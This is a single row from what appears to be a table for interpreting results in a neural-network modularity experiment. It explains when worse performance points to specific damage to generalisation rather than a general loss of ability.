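| Worse | Worse | Modularity had a cost, but it may be a general loss of ability. Only if the modular network also does worse than an ordinary one with equal loss is there evidence of specific damage to generalisation. |
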